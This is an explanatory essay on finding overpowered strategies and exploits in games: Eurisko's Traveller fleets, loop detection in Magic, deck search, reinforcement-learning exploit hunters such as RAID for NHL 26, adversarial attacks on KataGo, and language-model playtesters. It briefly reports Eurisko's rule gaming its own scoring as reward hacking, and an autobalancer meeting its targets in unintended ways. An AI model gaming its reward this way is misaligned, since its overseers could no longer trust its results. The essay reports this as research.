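Players are the ones who find flaws on a public test server, but the studio can still fix them before they spoil competitive matches, which is most of what a designer wants. Players also spotted the problems with Felidar Guardian and Nadu before release, but the cards were already printed.

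The number of hours played still matters. If 2,000 people each spend five hours on a test server, a strategy that takes 50,000 hours of play to find on average has about an 18% chance of turning up in those 10,000 hours, compared with 12% for the twelve office testers imagined earlier and 98% for the public on release day. The studio also learns only what people choose to share. Mebdi was also a streamer and explained the workaround in public. Teams would play on that patch at First Stand, an international tournament that same month, so a coach preparing for it would have had good reason to keep quiet.

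## Computer search for overpowered decks and rules

Designers can run a computer search before anyone else has the rules, and they see whatever it finds, whereas a coach who finds a workaround may save it for a tournament. A competitor ran the most famous search of this kind in 1981. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won the national championship of the science-fiction wargame *Traveller* with a fleet he had designed with the help of his program Eurisko. He had never played the game before entering.

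### Eurisko's fleets

Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 warships. A ship had about 50 settings, including its armor, engines and weapons, with around ten choices for each. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won.

Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains how the search worked. He typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, much like the fleets most players would bring. The program then repeated a cycle:

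1. Change the fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and throw out any design that breaks the rules.
2. Simulate a battle between the new fleet and an earlier one.
3. List the differences between winner and loser, and propose general rules that would explain the result, such as "more armor is better".
4. Test those rules against records of past battles. If several survive, design fleets that each follow one rule and break the others, and let them fight.
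5. Use the best rules to guide the next round of changes.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles over several weeks. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. Opponents typically brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In the first exchange, they would sink about fifteen of Lenat's ships and lose five of their own. After four exchanges, they had one ship left and Lenat had 46.

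The fleet also had a backup plan. In one simulated battle, a losing side's lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it. The rules let a player leave one ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs, and then effectively restart the battle. A fleet with an unhittable ship could therefore never lose. Lenat's opponent in the final surrendered after he explained this to them.

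*Traveller*'s designers had run their own computer search and missed all this. They had used linear programming, which finds the best total when the effects of each choice add up, and concluded that about twenty huge ships were best. A tiny unarmed ship adds almost nothing to such a total. It is valuable only because of the repair rule, the kind of interaction their model probably left out.

Eurisko also exploited smaller loopholes. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

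It is unclear how much credit Eurisko deserves. Lenat checked its work about every twelve hours, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even 40% is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. Outsiders couldn't check, because the code stayed private until Lenat died in 2023, according to LessWrong's page on Eurisko. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so somebody had come close to the main idea without Eurisko, but that player had no unhittable ship and no way to destroy one.

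The organisers responded by banning repairs during battle and changing other rules, and they announced the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. They closed the loopholes they knew about but didn't search the new rules for others, and the changes had created some. One rewarded a ship for sinking itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet. Many of Eurisko's general rules still applied, including one that recommended going almost to an extreme. Lenat won again, this time with fast ships that had no armor. He told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

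Eurisko also scored each of its rules by worth, and one new rule exploited a loophole in the scoring. The rule did nothing useful, but its score kept rising because it looked for the most valuable new concepts and recorded itself as their creator. This was an early case of reward hacking.

### Finding endless loops

Eurisko had to simulate whole battles to learn whether a design was good. But designers can detect an endless loop without playing the game if they write each ability as a list of resource changes.

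Imagine a game with two resources, mana and tokens. One ability spends a mana to make a token, which is (−1, +1). Another gives up a token for two mana, which is (+2, −1). Using each ability once gives:

(−1, +1) + (+2, −1) = (+1, 0)

The player has gained one mana and still has the same number of tokens, so they can do it again, forever.

For a larger game, a program looks for how many times to use each ability so that no resource falls overall and at least one rises. Linear programming suits this because the changes add up here. The program can search through every ability in the game at once, so it finds loops of three or four cards as well as pairs. It then has to check that a player can start the loop, which takes one mana in the example.

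The loop that Wizards of the Coast missed in 2017 fits this format. The three numbers are changes in the uses of Saheeli Rai a player has available, the arrivals of Felidar Guardian that can still trigger its ability, and the number of cats. Saheeli's copying ability is (−1, +1, +1), because it uses up Saheeli and creates a copy of Guardian, which is a cat. The Guardian's ability is (+1, −1, 0), because it uses up an arrival to make Saheeli usable again. Together they give (0, 0, +1), so each repetition adds a free cat.

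Somebody would have had to code what the Guardian does to planeswalkers, but the program would then have found Saheeli by itself.

The method can miss overpowered combinations that aren't loops. Using Skullclamp with a small creature changes a player's mana, creatures and cards by (−1, −1, +2). That is a very good trade, but it isn't a loop because the player runs out of mana or creatures. To catch it, designers would need a separate check on how many cards a player can get for each mana.

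A strict loop detector can also miss combos that depend on chance. With Nadu and Springheart Nantuko, each creature gives two cards, and each land among them makes another creature. If 40% of the deck is land, each creature produces only 0.8 new creatures on average, so the detector would report nothing. But a player who starts with five creatures gets ten cards, then about eight more, then 6.4, and so on. The expected total is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 cards, which is most of a deck.

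### Comparing decks in a payoff matrix

Many degenerate strategies contain no loop but beat too many other decks. To find these, designers can make a table, which game theorists call a payoff matrix, of how often each deck beats each of the others.

Suppose a format has three decks. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Then a fourth deck, D, is added that beats each of them 55% of the time. The table gives the win rate of the deck on the left.

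| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| D | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

Before D arrives, the mix is stable when a third of players use each deck. Every deck then wins half its matches, so nobody gains by switching. If more people play A, C does better, and players drift back toward equal thirds.

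D wins 55% against that mix, so players switch to it. Once everyone has switched, a player who goes back to A, B or C wins only 45%, so the new stable mix is D alone and the other three decks disappear from serious play.

D is not the best reply to every deck, though. Against A, C wins 60% of the time and D wins 55%. A designer who looked only for a deck that was the best reply to every deck would miss D.

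Dan Burdick's test, described earlier, would catch it, because no number in D's column is above 50%. Now suppose the designers add a deck, E, that beats D 60% of the time but wins only 40% against A, B and C. The stable mix becomes 40% D, 20% E and about 13% each of A, B and C, which had vanished before E was added.

A matrix only includes decks that somebody has thought of, and filling it in takes many games. After 1,000 games, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to tell 55% from 50%. Twenty decks make 190 pairs, so playing 1,000 games per pair would take 190,000 games, which programs can play but office testers can't.

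### Removing one card and playing on

A win-rate table shows that a deck is too strong but not which card is responsible. Counting how often players use each card is misleading, because an option can matter even if players rarely use it. Chess players, for example, move their knights much more than their kings, but a player who could never move the king would be in serious trouble.

Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed a better measure, which is how often a player still wins when forbidden to use a particular card or move. The opponent is equally skilled, knows about the restriction and takes advantage of it. In a symmetrical game, a win rate near 50% means that players can do without the card or move, and a rate near zero means they rarely win without it.

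The measure reveals imbalances that ordinary win rates don't. The dominant lineup in the earlier *Overwatch* example won only 52% of its matches overall, but a team forbidden from using it would win 40% of its matches against one that used it.

Designers can also reverse the restriction and make a player use one move at every opportunity. If that player still wins close to half the time, repeating the move is a degenerate strategy.

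Jaffe and colleagues tested their tool on an educational card game from their own laboratory, in which players compare fractions on red, green and blue monsters. The game was small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. The team needed extra cards that would keep all three monsters useful. With one candidate card, which added 1/2 to a fraction, a player who never used the green monster won 13.5% of games. Players who never used red or blue won less than 8%, so green was too weak. Adding 2/3 instead made blue too strong. After about twenty versions, they had a pair of cards they thought were worth testing with people.

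The tool therefore caught mistakes in its designers' drafts of a very simple game, but *Traveller* and *Magic* are far too big to solve this way. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) objects that restricted play requires expert knowledge of the game, a program that can play it, and several simulations that may take a lot of computing time. Somebody has to know the game well enough to choose what to forbid. If two overpowered cards do the same job, forbidding either one alone has little effect, so the designers have to think of forbidding both.

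### Searching for Hearthstone decks

Most published deck searches use *Hearthstone* because a free simulator called SabberStone implements its rules. Even with only the two original card sets, a player of any class can choose from 171 cards, which make about 1.42 × 10^35 possible 30-card decks.

An evolutionary search tests a set of decks in simulated games, keeps the best, swaps some of their cards and tests again. *Information theory and player archetype choice in Hearthstone* (2020) describes a search by García-Sánchez and colleagues whose decks outperformed popular deck types when a program played them. *The Many AI Challenges of Hearthstone* (2019) explains that this kind of search tends to converge on a small group of similar decks. A designer would rather see the best deck of every kind, since any of them could spoil the game.

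Quality-diversity search sorts decks into a grid and keeps the best one found for each square. In *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019) arranged decks by the average mana cost of their cards and by how much the costs varied. Their program changed one or more cards in an existing deck, played 200 games with the new deck, and put it in the matching square if it performed better than the deck already there. The grid grew to 20 by 20 squares. Each run tested 10,000 decks, and the 18 runs took 36 million games in total on a cluster of 500 processors.

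The card Sunwalker appeared in 99% of the best decks for one class and style of play. A card that is useful in so many different decks might be too strong, so the team weakened six common cards and searched again. With three fewer points of attack, Sunwalker appeared in about 29% of decks.

By contrast, Explosive Shot became more common after its cost rose from five mana to seven, with its share of one group of decks rising from 70% to 83%. SabberStone's computer player plans only to the end of the current turn and tends to use cards too early. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that the higher cost forced it to save the card until it had better targets. A person who can wait would gain nothing from the extra cost, so the result probably reflects a weakness in the computer player rather than a strength of the card.

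The study gives no evidence that Blizzard had missed an overpowered card. The cards were five years old, and the team didn't check its decks against strong human players. The team simulated only two styles, fast attack and slow control, because these were the easiest to program. This left out combo decks, the kind designers most need help with.

*Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) reduced the number of simulated games the search needed by adding a model that learns to predict how decks will perform. *Hearthstone* had over 2,500 cards by then, but the study used the same two original sets.

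### Two mistakes in The Sims Mobile

The clearest case of a search finding something a game's designers had missed comes from *The Sims Mobile*, a game without opponents in which players guide characters through careers and relationships. Before its release, de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues, most of them at the publisher Electronic Arts, asked the designers what worried them and wrote programs to investigate (*Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents*, 2018).

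The programs used A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route to a goal, and considered up to 2,000 situations before each action. One question was whether friendship, romance and rivalry took similar effort. In 1,000 simulated runs, the second stage of a romance needed about thirteen appointments, while stages of the other relationships needed three or four. The designers found in the settings that this stage required about twice as much experience as its equivalents, and changed it.

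While measuring careers, the team also found a mistake that nobody had asked about. Its program started one event for baristas, took a few actions, and then let the time run out. The second step of the event took more than twice the effort of the first but gave the same reward, so there was no point in continuing. The designers traced this to an error in the settings and fixed it.

Both were simple numerical mistakes that a person with a spreadsheet could have found, but nobody had. The barista event shows how search helps, because the program had no information about how players were supposed to play and chose the actions with the highest reward.

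### Programs that adjust the game

Other researchers have also tried to automate the repair. The search in *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019) changes cards instead of decks and gives high scores to sets of changes that bring the decks' win rates closer together.

Designers sometimes want unequal win rates. In *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020) let the designer draw a diagram of how often each strategy should beat each of the others. The program picks values for the game's settings, has computer players fight every matchup, and measures how far the results are from the diagram. It then repeats the process, using the results so far to choose the next values.

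They tested this on a small game they had written, in which three robots fight on a five-by-five grid. Its 16 adjustable settings make about 67 trillion combinations. The program tried 260 of them for each of two goals, and each attempt took about four days. The first goal was for each robot to beat the next 70% of the time, and the results were 68%, 69% and 64%. The second was for every matchup to be even, but one robot still beat another 64% of the time.

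Each of these figures comes from 50 games, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points. The program also kept the best of 260 noisy results, so some of the ones it kept probably looked good by luck.

In the even version, any robot could die from one or two hits, and one robot's special attack lasted so long that it was almost always on. Hernandez and colleagues had asked only for certain win rates, and their program came close to them with settings that made the matches very short. They call this value misalignment, an AI research term for a system that pursues a goal its designers didn't quite intend.

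In 2021, Google researchers trained a neural network for a similar purpose. It learned *Chimera*, a prototype card game the company had built, by playing against itself. The researchers then ran millions of games, far more than any office test could provide, to collect data on the game's balance. Because *Chimera* was only a prototype, they couldn't compare the network's discoveries with those of a large player base.

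A fairer test is to check predictions against what has already happened. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) attempts this with *Pokémon Showdown*, an online battle game, using past balance changes to test its predictions of which teams players will adopt after a change. Card publishers could test their own tools the same way, by giving them the cards from just before Felidar Guardian's release and seeing whether they find the loop.

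### When the computer plays badly

Every search that relies on simulated games is limited by how well its program plays. Suppose a combo deck wins 60% of its games when the player performs the combo correctly and 30% when they don't. If the program gets the combo right half the time, the deck wins only 45% of its games and the search discards it. Human testers might make the same mistake, but one of them might suspect that the deck would do better with more practice.

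The strongest decks are often the hardest to play. The best version of the Nadu deck used a complicated loop that many online players avoided, and a program that plans one turn at a time would probably not have used it either.

One precaution is to test cards with several different game-playing programs. In a study of the card game *Dominion* that de Mesentier Silva and colleagues describe, Mahlmann and colleagues used three programs and looked for cards that did well with all of them. This removes cards that suit only one program's way of playing, but it doesn't help if all three programs are too weak to play a combo.

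For very small games, a program can avoid this problem by calculating the best move. Kavanagh (2021) did this for the mobile game *RPGLite* in *Using probabilistic model checking to balance*, and worked out how much each move hurt a player's chances of winning. Large games still need programs that learn to play, and agents trained on video games have become very good at this.

### Turning the rules into code

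A search also needs a version of the rules that a computer can run quickly. de Mesentier Silva and colleagues first tried to make their program play the real *Sims* app, but it had to wait for every animation and navigate the menus, and they had to rewrite it whenever the game changed. They gave up and coded the rules they needed as a separate program, which ran about a thousand times faster. If such a program has a bug, though, the search may find a loophole that doesn't exist in the real game or miss one that does.

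Language models are making this work easier. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude Fable 5.2 to produce the first version of a shooting game from a single prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. It also describes Play2Code, in which a model writes a game, another program plays it and reports what happened, and the model uses the report to revise the code. A company could use similar tools to write a simulator for a card set and update it as the designers change the set.

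These tools are not yet a reliable way to judge balance. Luo and colleagues find that researchers have much better evidence on how well AI plays particular games than on whether its tests represent what human players will do. Automated and human testers can also find different faults, so a studio that replaced one with the other could miss some.

### Why no program can check all of Magic

Computer search also has a mathematical limit, because no program can predict the winner of every possible game of *Magic*. In 2019, Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick proved that *Magic* is Turing complete, meaning a game can carry out any computation. They arranged cards from a tournament-legal deck so that creature tokens act as a computer's memory and the cards' compulsory abilities rewrite it step by step. Neither player has any real decisions left, and the first player wins if and only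 if the computation stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible computation, whether it will stop. Therefore no program can determine, for every possible position in *Magic*, who will win, even if the players have no decisions left. It is also impossible to write a program that can take any cards in any position and always determine whether they lead to an endless chain.

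Designers can limit the search to loops of at most six abilities that two or three cards can form within a single turn. The number of cases is finite, so the search always finishes, although it misses longer loops. The resource method can also always give an answer, because it only adds and subtracts and leaves out conditions such as "if you control no creatures". Its answer applies to this simplified version of the game.

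A limited search is also practical. A computer that checks 1,000 combinations a second can check all 4.5 million pairs in a 3,000-card format in 75 minutes. The 4.5 billion triples would take one computer 52 days, or a hundred computers half a day. Designers could recheck the pairs after every late change, and a search for ways to trigger a card's new ability for little or no mana would have found the combination of Nadu and Shuko.

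## Learning agents that look for exploits

A designer can write a card's ability as a list of what it uses up and what it produces, then let a computer search for loops. That doesn't work for an ice hockey game, where a shot may beat the goalie only because the skater came in from one side at a certain speed. Studios look for exploits in games like this by using reinforcement learning to train agents that play them.

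A learning agent starts by pressing buttons more or less at random. Training then makes it repeat whatever raised its reward, whether or not the designers intended it. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple demonstration that Electronic Arts (EA) presented in 2020. In a small map for a shooting game, one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops players from walking through an object. A scripted agent followed the routes that designers mark out for computer-controlled characters, so it went around the wall every time. A learning agent, which gained reward for moving toward the next goal and lost the same amount for moving away, learned to walk straight through the wall.

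Bergdahl and colleagues argue that an agent's ignorance of how people are meant to play helps it find exploits, because a human tester who sees a wall usually goes around it. But the agent also can't tell that a shortcut through a wall is a mistake while a shortcut over a low fence is fine, so a person has to review what it did and decide which shortcuts are exploits.

Learning agents can also play a great deal. EA's setup handled about 30,000 actions a second, which the team equates to 3,000 people playing at once. At that rate, agents would take 67 hours to match the 200,000 hours that people played on release day in the earlier example. This comparison overstates what the agents can do, since they spend much of that time learning to walk, and a full commercial game runs far more slowly than a small test map.

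The EA team had left the hole in the wall on purpose. Their experiment shows that an agent can find this kind of flaw, but not how many it would find in a real game.

### Score, coverage and human-like play

A hockey game might have three faults: a shot that nearly always scores, a corner of the rink where players get stuck, and a control that beginners misunderstand. An agent rewarded for goals will find the shot but has no reason to go near the corner. An agent rewarded for visiting new places will find the corner but may never learn to shoot. An agent that copies human players may have trouble with the confusing control, but it will miss anything people don't think to try.

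On the EA maps, pursuing a score narrowed the agents' exploration. Early in training, they spread evenly over the map. Once they had learned the quickest route, nearly all of them took it, so they would have missed a second hole that saved no time. Another map had five places where a player could get stuck. The team found all five by marking where agents were when their time ran out. Getting stuck earns nothing, so the agents presumably reached these places while wandering clumsily during training.

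An earlier system, Wuji, tried to combine progress with exploration. Winning helps its agents find bugs because many appear only late in a game, and exploring helps because a winning route may miss them. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four automatic checks. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), these look for crashes, situations where the agent can't win, games that are too easy or too hard, and states that should be impossible. Tests on a simple maze and two commercial games found three bugs in the commercial games that nobody had planted and the developers hadn't known about.

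In 2021 the EA researchers who ran the wall experiment rewarded agents for novelty. According to Luo and colleagues, the agents covered more of a complex 3D map on which earlier exploration methods had done badly. But an agent strongly drawn to new places gets worse at the game's own goal, which is a much bigger problem when looking for a strategy that wins too often than when looking for holes in the floor.

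Playing like a person and finding bugs are separate skills, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. Luo and colleagues describe a study that measured both separately, in which researchers planted 45 bugs in three small games and counted how many each kind of agent exposed. They then used 427 recordings of human play to check how closely the agents behaved like people.

Rewarding an agent for its score is the obvious way to find degenerate strategies, because most of them win. But it won't reveal a strategy whose only fault is that it is tedious, because an agent doesn't get bored during ten-minute turns like Nadu's.

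### RAID and the goalie in *NHL 26*

EA's hockey game *NHL 26* has a computer-controlled goalie. If players discover a shot that it almost never stops, they will use that shot all the time. EA's human playtesters look for such shots in sessions that last hours, and they have to start again whenever a developer changes the goalie.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues trained agents to look for exploits in a development version of the game, using a method they call RAID (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, July 2026). Each agent controls one attacking player against the goalie, with no other skaters on the ice. It receives the position, speed and direction of the puck, the net and the goalie, along with its own last eight actions.

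The agent uses the same controls as a person, with one stick for skating, another for moving the hockey stick, and five buttons for feints that draw the goalie out of position. The team let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements. Without these limits, it might have found shots that depend on reactions no human has.

The agent gets a reward for every goal. To make learning easier, it also gets smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game's own formula rates as promising.

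This setup can find exploits, but it tends to find the same ones repeatedly. The team trained 20 separate agents from different random starting points, and each took between 16 and 152 minutes to train. Nine settled on a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven on a backhand shot from the right. A developer would have had to fix those two exploits and train again to learn about a third.

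RAID avoids the wait by withholding reward for strategies it already has on record:

1. Train an agent until it reaches a 90% scoring chance or stops improving.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals, and record the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless its scoring chance is below 10%.
4. Train a new agent from scratch. It gets no reward for a shot that matches the list.
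5. Repeat from step 2.

A shot matches the list if it is the same type as a recorded shot and is taken within two metres of it. If the list contains a backhand from a certain spot, a backhand from 1.5 metres away earns nothing, but a backhand from 2.5 metres away or a wrist shot from the same spot earns the full reward. The developers of *NHL 26* helped choose this rule. Playtesters who find the results too similar can change two metres to four without knowing anything about machine learning. They can also add shots to the list before training starts, such as ones the designers intended to be good.

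The deck searches described earlier fill all the squares of a grid at the same time, keeping the best deck in each. RAID trains its agents one after another, which is slower but keeps the target fixed while each agent learns. Fuchs and colleagues chose this approach because methods that learn during training what counts as different can become unstable in complicated games.

### What RAID found

The team ran RAID twice on a single PC. The run with ten agents took 14 hours, and the run with 30 took 48 hours. Together they found both of the ordinary agents' patterns and eight more. The rule only concerns the moment of the shot, but it also changed how the agents approached the shot. Two agents shot from almost the same place but skated in from opposite sides, because one was setting up a backhand and the other a snapshot.

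The longer run found new strategies less and less often. All of its first ten agents passed the 10% threshold, as did six of the next nine, but only three of the last eleven before the team stopped. If every agent took about the same time, each new strategy took 1.6 hours to find at the beginning and nearly six hours at the end.

Some agents found ways to score without shooting, which exposed a flaw in RAID. The team was looking for strategies that nobody expected, but had assumed that scoring requires a shot. The program therefore recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so these goals never reached the list. The team fixed this by using the puck's last position before the goal.

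Recording the average position of an agent's shots can also allow the next agent to repeat its strategy. One agent alternated between two spots, and about a third of its shots fell outside the two-metre circle around their average. If an agent used two spots five metres apart equally often, the average would lie 2.5 metres from each, so both would be outside the circle and the next agent could earn full reward for copying them. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before averaging them.

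### What six matching exploits are worth

When the team showed the results of its first run to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The agents had no hints and used the same controls as human players, so this is good evidence that the method finds the kind of exploit testers look for.

The test used an outdated version of the game that still contained those six exploits. It doesn't show that RAID can find an exploit that testers have missed. Fuchs and colleagues also don't say how many exploits the testers had found in total, and six out of seven would be much more impressive than six out of thirty. They keep the six matches secret so players can't use them, which is sensible but means nobody outside the company can check them. A stronger test would be to run RAID on a new version before the testers see it, then compare the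 two lists.

RAID also can't determine which of its strategies are exploits. A good hockey game needs some shots that usually go in, so a person has to decide whether a shot fairly rewards skill or exploits a flaw in the goalie's behavior. The agents shorten the search for candidates, which could be very useful to a studio that changes its goalie every week, since the PC can run unattended over a weekend.

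A second run does not reliably show whether a fix worked, because each of the two runs found at least one strategy that the other missed. An exploit can be absent from the second list because the agents happened to settle on something else.

Suppose a run finds a given exploit 80% of the time when it is present, and half of all attempted fixes fail (both numbers are made up). Out of 100 attempted fixes, 50 fail, and the run misses the exploit in 10 of those cases. It also finds nothing in the 50 cases where the fix worked, so 10 of the 60 clean results, or 17%, follow a failed fix. Three clean runs in a row would bring that share below 1%, but at 14 hours each they would take almost two days.

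Rerunning the old agent against the changed goalie doesn't show whether the exploit is fixed either. The agent learned the old goalie's exact behavior, so a small change can make it fail even if a person could still score the same way. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that a playtester has to copy the exploit by hand and see whether it still works.

### Agents trained to beat one opponent

In most competitive games, the opponent learns from its mistakes, unlike the goalie in *NHL 26*. Developers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. The agent can become very strong but still have a weakness that its copies never attack, because they play the way it does.

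DeepMind dealt with this problem in AlphaStar, its 2019 program for *StarCraft II*, by training a league of agents. The main agents had to play well against every opponent, while exploiter agents only had to find weaknesses. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, and others trained against the whole league. Even a crude early attack that any prepared opponent would stop was useful, because the main agents then had to learn to stop it. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players.

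OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, also from 2019, needed no separate exploiters, since each team attacked the other's weaknesses. In a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps, hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place first. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers found that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on an object. The researchers had not expected this. The flaw had been there from the start, but the seekers had little use for it until the hiders blocked easier methods. RAID's list blocks easier methods for its next agent in a similar way.

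The most striking results come from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and the number it examines, called visits, is a rough measure of how much computation it uses. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

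*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would answer a move. The attacker learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and could win even at ten million. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

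Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the ring, and Tseng and colleagues call such attackers' play weak and degenerate. The flaw had not shown up in millions of games of excellent Go because no strong player would normally play like that.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo has been hard to fix, even though the attack is easy to explain. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers that beat all of them.

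KataGo's developer had already tried the most direct defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's training games began from positions that contained the ring. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further against the new version, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from zero to 92% with a variation on the ring. They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for nothing. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training, but another attacker still won 56% of its games against the strongest version from May 2024, which was playing at more than 65,000 visits.

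Next, the team alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker that had not taken part in those rounds still won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training as KataGo. It won less often when KataGo searched longer, so the defensive training had some effect.

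The third defence replaced the program's type of neural network, in case the old one was bad at recognising rings. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only copies of itself and so has little incentive to explore unusual positions.

Training KataGo against known attacks protected it well against those attacks, but testing it only with them would have missed its remaining weaknesses. A game studio that checks a fix only by repeating the old exploit runs the same risk, and would do better to run a new search as well. For much the same reason, researchers have begun to train agents specifically to look for exploits in AI training environments.

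The ring beats certain Go programs, but it isn't a degenerate strategy in Go because the game's rules are fine. In RAID, by contrast, a weakness in the goalie is a flaw in the game because the goalie is part of it.

In a game between players, an exploiter is more useful for testing whether a suspected strategy is degenerate. Burdick's team built a deck just to beat the strategy they suspected, and a studio could train an agent to do the same. If the agent practises only against that strategy and still can't win half its games, the strategy is probably degenerate. If it wins easily, a counter may exist, and the designers can add it to their table of win rates. They should then check that people can play the counter, and that it beats the strategy itself rather than a weakness in the program playing it.

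### Language models as playtesters

A learning agent needs a reward function and a long training run for each game, whereas a language model can start from an instruction such as "finish this quest and report anything that looks wrong", and can explain why something looks wrong. Since 2025 several teams have measured how well this works, usually by letting a model play a game with known bugs and counting how many of them it reports.

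*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a tester for large online role-playing games. TITAN summarizes the game state, suggests about five sensible actions, and prompts the language model to rethink its plan after 20 actions without progress. The team tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 20 tasks from two commercial games, using bugs the developers had already recorded. TITAN found 82% of the bugs, compared with 45.5% for Wuji, which the team rebuilt for the comparison, and about 18% for human testers.

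The three human testers were professionals who had never worked on these games. They completed every task, which TITAN did not, but saw only 27% of the possible situations in one game and 41% in the other. They did what the instructions said and moved on. One task asked players to defeat six enemies but sometimes counted as finished after five. TITAN exposed the error by leaving in the middle of the fight. People who kept going until they had defeated all six never noticed it.

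The percentages also come from only eleven bugs, all in one game, and correspond to finding nine, five and two of them. For the other game, the study's tables give different counts for Wuji (four bugs or two) and for the humans (three or one), but both give six for TITAN. TITAN also found four bugs that the developers hadn't known about, but roughly 30% of its alarms were false.

Models did worse in *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), a larger test with 124 bugs across 30 small games. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48% of the bugs when it could read the design documents and source code, and 35% when it could only play. With that access, it had found 25% after 50 steps and 48% after 500. At the end, it was still finding more of the hardest bugs, which require remembering something from much earlier in the game.

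Even 48% may be too high, because the list of bugs came from an AI tester. While building the games, Jiang and colleagues collected 378 reports of possible bugs and asked three experts to check them, who rejected 254. A bug that no program had reported could not get onto the list, so the test leaves out some of the bugs that models find hardest.

The newest results come from Riot Games. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, which lets an ordinary language model play a role-playing game through commands such as "go to" and "talk to". The game is unpublished and nobody has written about it online, so the model can't rely on a walkthrough it saw in training. The researchers prepared 48 sets of quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug. Another model, which had access to the answers, judged Buddy's reports.

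| Tester | Known bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN with GPT-4o | 82% | 30% |
| GBQA, best model | 48% | Not measured for the tested models |
| Buddy with GPT-6 Luna | 44% | 8% of reports |
| Buddy with GPT-6.1 Sol | 54% | 3% of reports |
| Buddy with GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 0% of reports |
| Buddy with Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 11% of reports |

The three studies used different games and bugs, so the table can't show which system is best. Even Riot's test had only 48 bugs, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could be luck. The low rate of false alarms is the more useful result, because a studio will soon stop reading reports if two out of three are wrong, as GBQA's experts found when they checked theirs.

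One objection to tests with planted bugs is that they reward finding what is already known. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo, 2022) quotes a person in the games industry who was shown research of this kind and replied, "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about." Planted bugs are still the only way to learn what share of bugs a tester misses, because nobody can count the unknown ones. Riot's test partly addresses the objection by also counting bugs that nobody planted, of which GPT-6 Astra found eleven.

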